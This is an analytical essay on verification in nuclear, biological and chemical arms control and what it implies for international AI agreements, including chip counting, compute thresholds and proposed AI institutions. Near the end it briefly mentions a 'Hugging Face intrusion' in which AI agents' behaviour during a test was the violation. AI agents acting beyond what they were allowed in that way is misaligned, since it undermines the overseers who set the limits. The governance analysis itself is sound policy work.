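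## How nuclear rivals checked each other's weapons

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals, each checked the other's weapons itself, without an agency like the IAEA. Such checks are much harder to accept than a visit from an international agency, because an enemy officer who counts missiles also learns where they are, how well they are guarded and perhaps how to destroy them.

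The two countries therefore accepted the least intrusive methods first. They took almost a quarter of a century to move from distant sensors to inspectors at a factory gate.

### The test ban of 1963

In the early 1960s American, British and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Distant sensors could detect an explosion in the air, under water or in space, but seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to a fixed number of suspicious tremors each year. It had once asked for about 20 visits, but by early 1963 it had come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and regarded the inspectors largely as spies.

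The gap between three and seven inspections may not have mattered much. If the sensors left 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked their sites at random, seven visits would find the test 14% of the time and three visits 6%. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious places, but neither number of visits would have given much assurance on its own.

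The negotiators avoided the problem of inspections by limiting the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 to tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where no inspections were needed. Both sides went on testing underground for decades.

Sensors have improved greatly since then. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a network, designed to have 300 stations, that detects the sound waves of an explosion and samples the air for its particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty behind it, the comprehensive test ban of 1996, has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, eight of which had not ratified when Baker wrote. Verification was the main obstacle to a comprehensive ban in 1963, but it cannot fully explain why the 1996 treaty is not in force.

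### Satellites and SALT I

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first agreements to limit the US and Soviet arsenals. One capped long-range missiles and the other defences against them. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections as espionage, so each side checked the other's compliance using its own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence, known as national technical means.

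American proposals in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles failed, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to better satellites. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to see from orbit, so each side could now count the other's without asking permission. The two sides also agreed not to interfere with this monitoring, which ruled out jamming satellites or hanging nets over missiles.

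The agreements could limit only what satellites could see. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose, so SALT I capped launchers and did not limit warheads. Both countries then added warheads to their arsenals without breaking the agreement, by fitting several to each missile.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban.

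In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realized that the same terms would let Soviet inspectors walk through US factories with secret radar and stealth technology. Coe and Vaynman report that the US government concluded it could not accept its own terms, and that the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

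The second round, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded with much narrower access. The Americans now asked to monitor a single production plant, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments knew that the narrower scheme could miss some violations.

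Under the INF Treaty, a team of up to 30 foreign monitors lived beside a missile plant and watched it day and night without going inside. A fence with sensors surrounded the plant, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates. There the monitors could measure it, weigh it or, if necessary, X-ray it. The INF Treaty and its successor, START I, used this method at three plants in total.

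The permitted Soviet SS-25 missile looked the same from outside as the banned SS-20, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. But the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart without opening them.

### Data exchanges and the end of New START

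START I (1991) extended inspections to the long-range missiles at the core of each side's deterrent, and New START (2010) simplified the system. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their types and locations, and reported any changes. Inspectors then checked the list.

Detailed lists of weapons make it easier to catch a government that lies. If Russia reported only a total number of missiles, the United States would have to find most of the bases to prove the total false, but if Russia reported a number for each base, a visit to one could expose the lie. Baker gives yearly inspection quotas of between 10 and 28 for the INF Treaty, START I and New START. New START allowed 18, with ten for bases with weapons ready for use and eight for other sites. Hosts escorted the inspectors everywhere and checked their equipment for spying devices, and inspectors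 could check any equipment supplied by the host for signs of sabotage.

START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors counted the actual warheads on a chosen missile, with a soft cover over them to hide their exact shape. The negotiators dropped START I's permanent teams at factory gates, reportedly because the teams cost a lot and found little. They kept an exchange of data from missile test flights because some senators wanted it, although the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought it unnecessary.

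The record of these inspections is good but hard to interpret. Neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed, so nobody knows whether the inspectors would have caught such an attempt. The one accusation of serious secret cheating came twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. The United States later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but it did not save the treaty.

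New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending its ban on hiding missiles from satellites. The United States and Russia now have no treaty that caps their long-range nuclear weapons or lets either side inspect them. They again rely on satellites and spies to monitor each other's weapons, and they have a hotline for crises.

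Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and that they do not seem to be today. War on the Rocks is more hopeful, noting that states have also managed arms control in tense times. Any successor to New START would probably have to account for China as well, since American planners expect to face two major nuclear rivals by 2030.

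### When inspections make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough. They ask why states so often refuse.

They answer with a bargaining model. In each period, country A offers country B a share of something they both want, worth 1 in total. B can keep to a deal not to arm, or secretly try to arm and demand more once it succeeds. If A notices an attempt, it can respond with war or an arms race, which the model treats alike because both are costly ways for A to protect its position.

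A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The versions below use simpler notation than the original and cover the case in which inspections leave A better placed for a conflict.

Transparency: δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Security: 1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
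| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.2 |
| t | Chance that A notices an attempt that has not succeeded | varies |
| N | What B gets from a conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| C | What B gets if there is no deal | 3 |
| W | What A gets from a conflict with an unarmed B | 6.5, or more with inspections |
| P | What B gets if A catches and punishes it | 3, or less with inspections |
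| S | What a deal saves: 1/(1 − δ) − W − P | 0.5 |

The transparency condition is about deterring B. The left side is the benefit of the deal, which B may lose, multiplied by the chance that its attempt to cheat becomes known. (A successful attempt always becomes known, because B then reveals its new weapons to get a better offer.) The right side is what B can hope to gain by cheating.

The security condition protects B from A. Inspectors may learn things that would help A in a conflict, which raises W. The total value of the dispute over all periods, 1/(1 − δ), has to be large enough to outweigh both A's temptation to attack while it has the advantage and B's temptation to expel the inspectors and start arming.

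With the invented numbers in the table, the total value is 10. Suppose A's satellites would notice 30% of B's attempts. Without inspections, A would have to notice about 51% to deter B, so B must let inspectors in. The result then depends on how much else the inspectors learn.

If each extra ten percentage points of detection shifts 0.05 from B's value in a conflict to A's, then at 60% detection W rises to 6.65 and P falls to 2.85. The transparency condition holds, since the left side is 0.288 and the right side is 0.264. The security condition also holds, at 9.94 against a limit of 10. If the same ten points shift 0.2 instead, both conditions fail at 60% detection.

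| Chance of detection | Small leak: B deterred? | Small leak: B safe? | Large leak: B deterred? | Large leak: B safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 80% | Yes | No | Yes | No |

With the small leak, any detection rate between about 53% and 74% supports a deal. With the large leak, A would need a rate of at least 67% to deter B, but B is safe only up to 41%, so no level of inspection works, even though both countries would be better off with a deal.

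The model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, some level of imperfect inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Agreement fails because inspectors also pick up other information.

The historical evidence fits this fairly well. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could easily see, but not aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspections of aircraft might have worked, but Britain feared they would show France how poorly prepared Britain was. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Saddam obstructed the inspectors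 even though he had ended his weapons programmes by 1996, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases are, not that the trade-off caused 40% of arming. Their model also assumes that both sides know what a conflict would be worth to each of them. The American government did not know this about Iraq, and in the INF talks the Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them.

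### Checks that confirm one fact

If leaks are the obstacle, inspectors need methods that show them less. The soft cover over New START warheads is a simple example. An information barrier is an electronic device that takes a detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. For instance, to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, the device might measure the radiation from the warhead's plutonium. That measurement could reveal the design, but the inspector would see only the light.

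Both sides have to trust the same box. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows a green light whatever it measures. Inspectors can test the box on known materials and seal it between visits, but they might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed solving this problem with an idea from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version for warheads never records the secret design. The host fires neutrons through a warhead at a grid of detectors, and the number that gets through at each point depends on the design. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring it up to a fixed total.

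Suppose the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point. The host preloads the detector at that point with 700, so it reads 1,000 after the test. Every other detector also reads 1,000, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns only that the object matches. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through at the same point would give a reading of 1,150.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a second warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one taken from a missile chosen at random. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on which object. A host who has loaded one set to suit the dummy goes undetected half the time. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of going undetected every time is 1/32, or about 3%.

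The method confirms that two objects are the same, so it depends on having one warhead that everybody accepts as real. It also cannot detect warheads that the host never declared. No arms control treaty has used it.

### Baker's lessons for AI treaties

Baker did his research mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. His optimism depends on two preparations. Researchers must develop ways of inspecting AI chips that protect secrets at an acceptable price, for which the warhead checks are a rough model. Governments should start with a limited inspection system whose powers they can easily widen after a scare. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake.

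Some of the concessions that overseeing AI would require have precedents. Governments may not want to reveal where their largest data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

The dates in Baker's account suggest that such preparation can take decades. The superpowers took 15 years to go from satellite monitoring to resident inspectors, and 19 to reach inspections of long-range missiles. The comprehensive test ban came 33 years after the partial one, and its sensor network was still under construction a quarter-century later. If early superintelligence is only a couple of years away, as Altman thinks possible, such gradual trust-building would come far too late.

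But these intervals may overstate the problem. The United States began to focus on limited inspections for the INF Treaty in 1986 and signed it the next year. Much of the earlier delay was political, and negotiators with a tested method can move quickly once their leaders want a deal. That is a good reason to develop the methods now, though having them ready does not mean leaders will want a deal.

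### Counting warheads and counting software

These methods may be hard to apply to AI because software, unlike a warhead, is not a physical object. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check against an objective standard, while nobody has a comparable measurement that shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still too immature to settle disputes between experts, let alone between rival governments. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for inspecting software.

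The nuclear treaties did not count every warhead. SALT I counted launchers, START I assigned warheads to missiles by formula, and New START left out warheads in storage. For most of its history, arms control has relied on counting something large and visible that a forbidden weapon would need. Baker proposes doing the same for AI by counting specialised chips, each of which would keep a tamper-evident log of its activity.

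Chips are a worse proxy for banned training than silos were for missiles, because a silo has no use except to hold a missile. The same chips can train a banned model, train a harmless one or answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit the military use of a technology without giving up its civilian value. In this respect, data centres resemble the aircraft factories of the 1930s more than the missile fields of the 1970s. Inspectors would need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing.

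Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden warhead matters less when the other side already has a hundred. A ban on a certain kind of AI model would be closer to a limit of zero, since a single violation could be decisive and a developer could copy the result. The temptation to cheat would therefore be high, and so would the detection rate needed to deter it.

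The second difficulty is that inspectors could learn more than they came to check. In the model, inspections are safer at civilian companies' sites that have no role in national security. Many AI data centres used to fit this description, but Fujimoto and Benz list partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors. A large data centre may also hold model weights worth stealing, so an unrestricted inspection would probably fail the security condition.

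An information barrier for chips is therefore almost a requirement for AI, whereas a cloth cover was often enough for nuclear treaties. Baker and four colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes that inspectors identify which models, data and code a data centre had used and then run agreed tests on them confidentially. It outlines a plausible answer to every practical obstacle it identifies, but warns that many of the necessary devices do not yet exist or have never been tested against a serious attempt to fool them.

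## The ban on biological weapons and its lack of inspection

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states but no inspectors (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The negotiators left out intrusive on-site inspections because both the United States and the Soviet Union had strong reservations about them (Arms Control Association, *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*). A government that suspects another of cheating can only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

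The United States gave up little by signing. It had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military saw limited use for weapons whose effects depend on the wind.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes, and its ban applies regardless of an organism's origin or method of production.

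In August 2026 James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses, meant only to attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. The wording of the 1972 convention would already cover a virus designed this way as a weapon. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The BWC's members already largely have such a ban, but they lack a way to find out who is breaking it.

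Inspection is difficult because the ban depends on what materials and equipment are for. An IAEA inspector who finds highly enriched uranium at an undeclared site has a strong case, because there are few innocent explanations, but finding anthrax and a large fermenter proves much less, since a vaccine maker may need both. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason. According to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries because brewing equipment can also produce germs for weapons.

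### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and broke it on an enormous scale. About two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its scientists, working alongside older military laboratories, secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By the highest estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Western governments had suspicions but little idea of the scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a physician who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, revealed much more after moving to the United States in 1992.

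An accident had nearly exposed the programme a decade before Pasechnik did. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does occur in livestock, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story plausible.

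Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden showed that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. The team also mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, directly downwind of the compound on 2 April. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted that the military was responsible. So even a mass poisoning in a large city took 13 years to explain, and investigators got in only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and almost a gram, far less than the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

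### Visits to Russia and Iraq in the 1990s

Pasechnik's account gave the American and British governments enough evidence to press for access. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing clouds of germs and far more production capacity than vaccine research seemed to require. Their hosts said all the work was defensive.

In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's facilities. The Russians used their visits to make accusations of their own, including one about a Pfizer site in Indiana where the US Army had built a germ weapons plant during the Second World War. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the arrangement gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, and the US State Department says that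 Russia still has an offensive programme.

UN inspectors did better in Iraq, where a defeated government had to let them in. They used a rough version of the IAEA's material balance. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, and it could not account for much of the rest. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspections can therefore find a biological weapons programme, though these inspectors had powers that no government has accepted voluntarily.

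### The protocol of 2001

The BWC's members tried to add verification during the same decade. In 1991 they created a group of government experts to evaluate possible methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The group studied 21 measures, from satellite imaging to on-site sampling. It reported in 1993 that none would be enough by itself but some combinations could be useful. Members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, in 1995.

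According to USINFO (2001), a US government news service, the negotiators had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages by 2001, and their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, turned it into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, governments would declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would pay routine visits to some of them and could investigate a specific accusation at short notice. Supporters wanted these measures to make any government thinking of cheating less sure it could hide the work, though they did not expect them to catch every violation.

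By 25 July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a deal. That day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the text would "do little" to deter countries seeking biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, and that the United States could not support it "even with changes". A senior official in Washington said the draft added nothing to American verification capabilities, USINFO reported. The administration also feared that visits would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets.

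Critics replied that several of these fears had no basis in the text, which let the host protect sensitive information. The American objections that visits were too weak to find a weapons programme and that they would expose a company's best secrets can both be true, though critics could point to a tension between them. A cheat has months to prepare and can move the incriminating work elsewhere, while an honest company keeps its valuable strains and processes in the plant it has declared. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, the visits would have raised the chance of detection only slightly while exposing a good deal of sensitive information.

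James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the convention, thought the protocol was worth having despite its flaws. He told a congressional hearing that finishing it would make the United States safer, according to the introduction to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Mahley's testimony at the same hearing.

About six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed some of the American biodefence work that inspectors might have asked about. Pentagon staff had used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small germ plant in Nevada, where they made harmless stand-ins for anthrax. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government described both projects as defensive, and they may well have been legal if judged by their purpose, though American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iraq.

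*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the other countries decided not to finish the protocol without the United States. The group broke up in August, unable even to agree on its final report (Acronym Institute, 2001). The United States usually gets the blame, but the talks might have failed anyway. Some governments were holding out for concessions that Washington and its allies would have found hard to accept, and the old dispute over export controls on biological equipment and materials was still unresolved.

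### The working group of 2022–2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group held its ninth session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. On the opening day, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had already accepted in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. The group works by consensus, so a single objection can block a passage. Iran and Russia have been the main objectors in recent sessions.

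CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the week delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft report. Success is further away than this figure suggests, because governments can withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole fails, and the unresolved passages include some of the hardest. Among these, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names restrictions on trade in biological materials and technology, which also divided governments in 2001.

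The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors, because the draft report would create another working group to discuss possible verification measures.

### The American proposal to verify with AI

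President Trump surprised specialists on 23 September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel accepts that AI cannot close the verification gap by itself, but he saw a rare opportunity because the United States had resisted legally binding verification for decades.

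The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, is much less hopeful. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no policy paper followed. On 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed uses for AI such as helping governments fill in their voluntary reports, flagging worrying research and screening synthetic DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it to AI.

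An AI system that searched papers, purchases and shipping records could read more than any inspectorate, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose that 2,000 laboratories worldwide have suitable equipment, that one of them is making weapons, and that the system flags 90% of weapons laboratories and 2% of innocent ones. These figures are invented, and a real system might do worse. The system would probably flag the guilty laboratory, along with about 40 innocent ones, so each flagged laboratory would have a roughly 2% chance of being the guilty one. Inspectors would then have to visit all 41 and judge what each was for, and the convention has never had such inspections. The system could still be useful, because 41 visits are far easier to arrange than 2,000, but only if governments agreed to the visits.

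### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual use

Chemistry has the same dual-use problem, but governments agreed on inspections for it in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention's ban also depends on purpose, so even a previously unknown poison is illegal as a weapon. But its negotiators added lists of chemicals, called schedules, and annual quantities, which inspectors use to decide where to look.

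| Group | Example | Plant must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, few peaceful uses | Sarin | Almost any amount | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2, some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3, large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
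| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as research and testing gas masks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year. Inspectors compare a plant's records with its equipment and can take samples to check for listed chemicals that should not be there. They are entitled to visit based on the quantity of chemicals alone, so they do not need to work out the owner's intentions first.

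Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make reasonable efforts to answer the accusation another way.

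The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of a site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. A government that requests one could be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, could reveal its intelligence sources, and would probably face a request in return. The possibility of such an inspection may deter some cheating, though Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013.

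The OPCW's quantities work because a chemical attack on a military scale takes tonnes of material. Biological weapons have no equivalent quantity. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, weighing some 280 grams at a trillionth of a gram each. Real cultures run out of food and space long before that, but an inspector still cannot treat a missing gram of bacteria like missing plutonium or nerve agent, because the thief can grow more.

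### Where AI resembles biology

Like bacteria, a finished AI model can be multiplied, and its owner can make as many copies as the available hardware will run. As with bacteria, its purpose can also be hard to determine. A model that helps a chemist design medicines may help someone else design poisons, and testing what the model can do will not show how people intend to use it.

AI may even spread more easily than biological weapons. Lewis argues that these weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He overstates how rarely anyone has used them, since Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the Second World War and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. He may also underrate how hard they are to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. Much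 of the necessary skill comes from laboratory practice and is missing from written recipes, whereas a copied AI model keeps all the abilities it gained in training.

Training a frontier model is much more like enriching uranium. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. Few companies can supply the chips, and a building that draws that much power is hard to hide. Running one copy of the finished model may take only a single eight-chip server, which draws about 11 kilowatts and would fit in a cupboard.

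*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets much the same boundary. Its methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and it deliberately excludes smaller projects.

The boundary moves as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold of 10^25 would miss it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute. This would keep the rule current, but each reduction would cover more companies and smaller data centres, until inspectors faced a problem like the one breweries pose for a biological weapons ban. A compute threshold is therefore a temporary measure, and its value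 depends on what governments do before models need little compute to reach the same abilities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention looks like the best model for this mixture among the older treaties. An AI agreement could ban certain purposes outright, however small the project, and use a compute threshold to decide which sites inspectors visit routinely. Below that threshold, it would have little more than the BWC has, which is a rule that most governments accept and no regular way to check compliance. Releasing a model's weights to the public immediately puts the model in the same position, however large the data centre that trained it.

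Even above the threshold, counting chips would not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the violation was the agents' behavior during a test that a sensible rule would permit.

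## International institutions proposed for AI

Several international bodies already deal with frontier AI, but none can enter a laboratory or stop a training run. Proposals for stronger institutions differ on whom to check and whether the largest training runs should go ahead.

### What exists now

The nearest thing to an inspectorate is a network of national AI institutes whose technical staff test new models. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met that November. China is not a member, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a count of five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Companies take part voluntarily, and the British institute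 has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. One of them is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise research on AI's benefits and risks each year but do not tell governments what to do. The panel does not cover military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. It had no way to investigate that month's Hugging Face intrusion before the companies announced it.

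The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments, companies and campaigners compare policies but do not make rules. The General Assembly scheduled one session for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, give a useful picture of what is still missing. They list eight jobs for international bodies, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and group them into four possible institutions:

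- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN panel now roughly does this.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that lack it, much as the Gavi partnership does with vaccines.
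- An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in each proposed institution. The Safety Project, for instance, might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most dangerous models. The Governance Organization would need to give states a reason to join, and its standards would need to stay relevant as the technology changes. Most later proposals are versions of the Governance Organization.

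### Checking governments or checking companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether each government supervises its airlines properly, and has little direct involvement with companies. Other governments decide how to respond to a bad result. The United States, for example, restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works similarly. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them.

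*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization on this pattern, which would certify countries rather than firms. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so a country that broke them would risk losing its own certificate. There is some evidence for relying on trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims, but that treaties on trade and finance, and those that could be enforced, did better.

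The threat of exclusion works best against small countries. If the United States lost its certificate, European governments would have to refuse a vast range of products made with the help of American AI, and they probably wouldn't. The plan also covers only civilian AI. And an auditor who examined American law and the competence of its regulators could have approved of both without learning about the message board inside OpenAI.

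Belfield's International AI Agency would inspect companies' projects directly, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, though he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. He would build it in five stages. National institutes would test new models, then share their methods through the network, and governments would turn these methods into standards at international summits. The agency would then compare what companies publish with what independent testers find, and finally audit data centres. A parallel register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan.

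The early stages have gone unevenly since he wrote in 2024. The institutes began testing. The governments at Seoul had also hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit produced no agreed thresholds. Britain and the United States didn't even sign its general declaration.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because China resents the chip export controls and the allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency could still make Western laboratories safer, but it would do little about a race with China, and China could easily see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

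Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty has to include both countries. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves most of the work to the national institutes but gives their findings legal force. An institute examines each model above a compute threshold during training. If the institute is not convinced that the risks are acceptable, the government must ensure that development pauses. Ideally, they would apply this to military models too.

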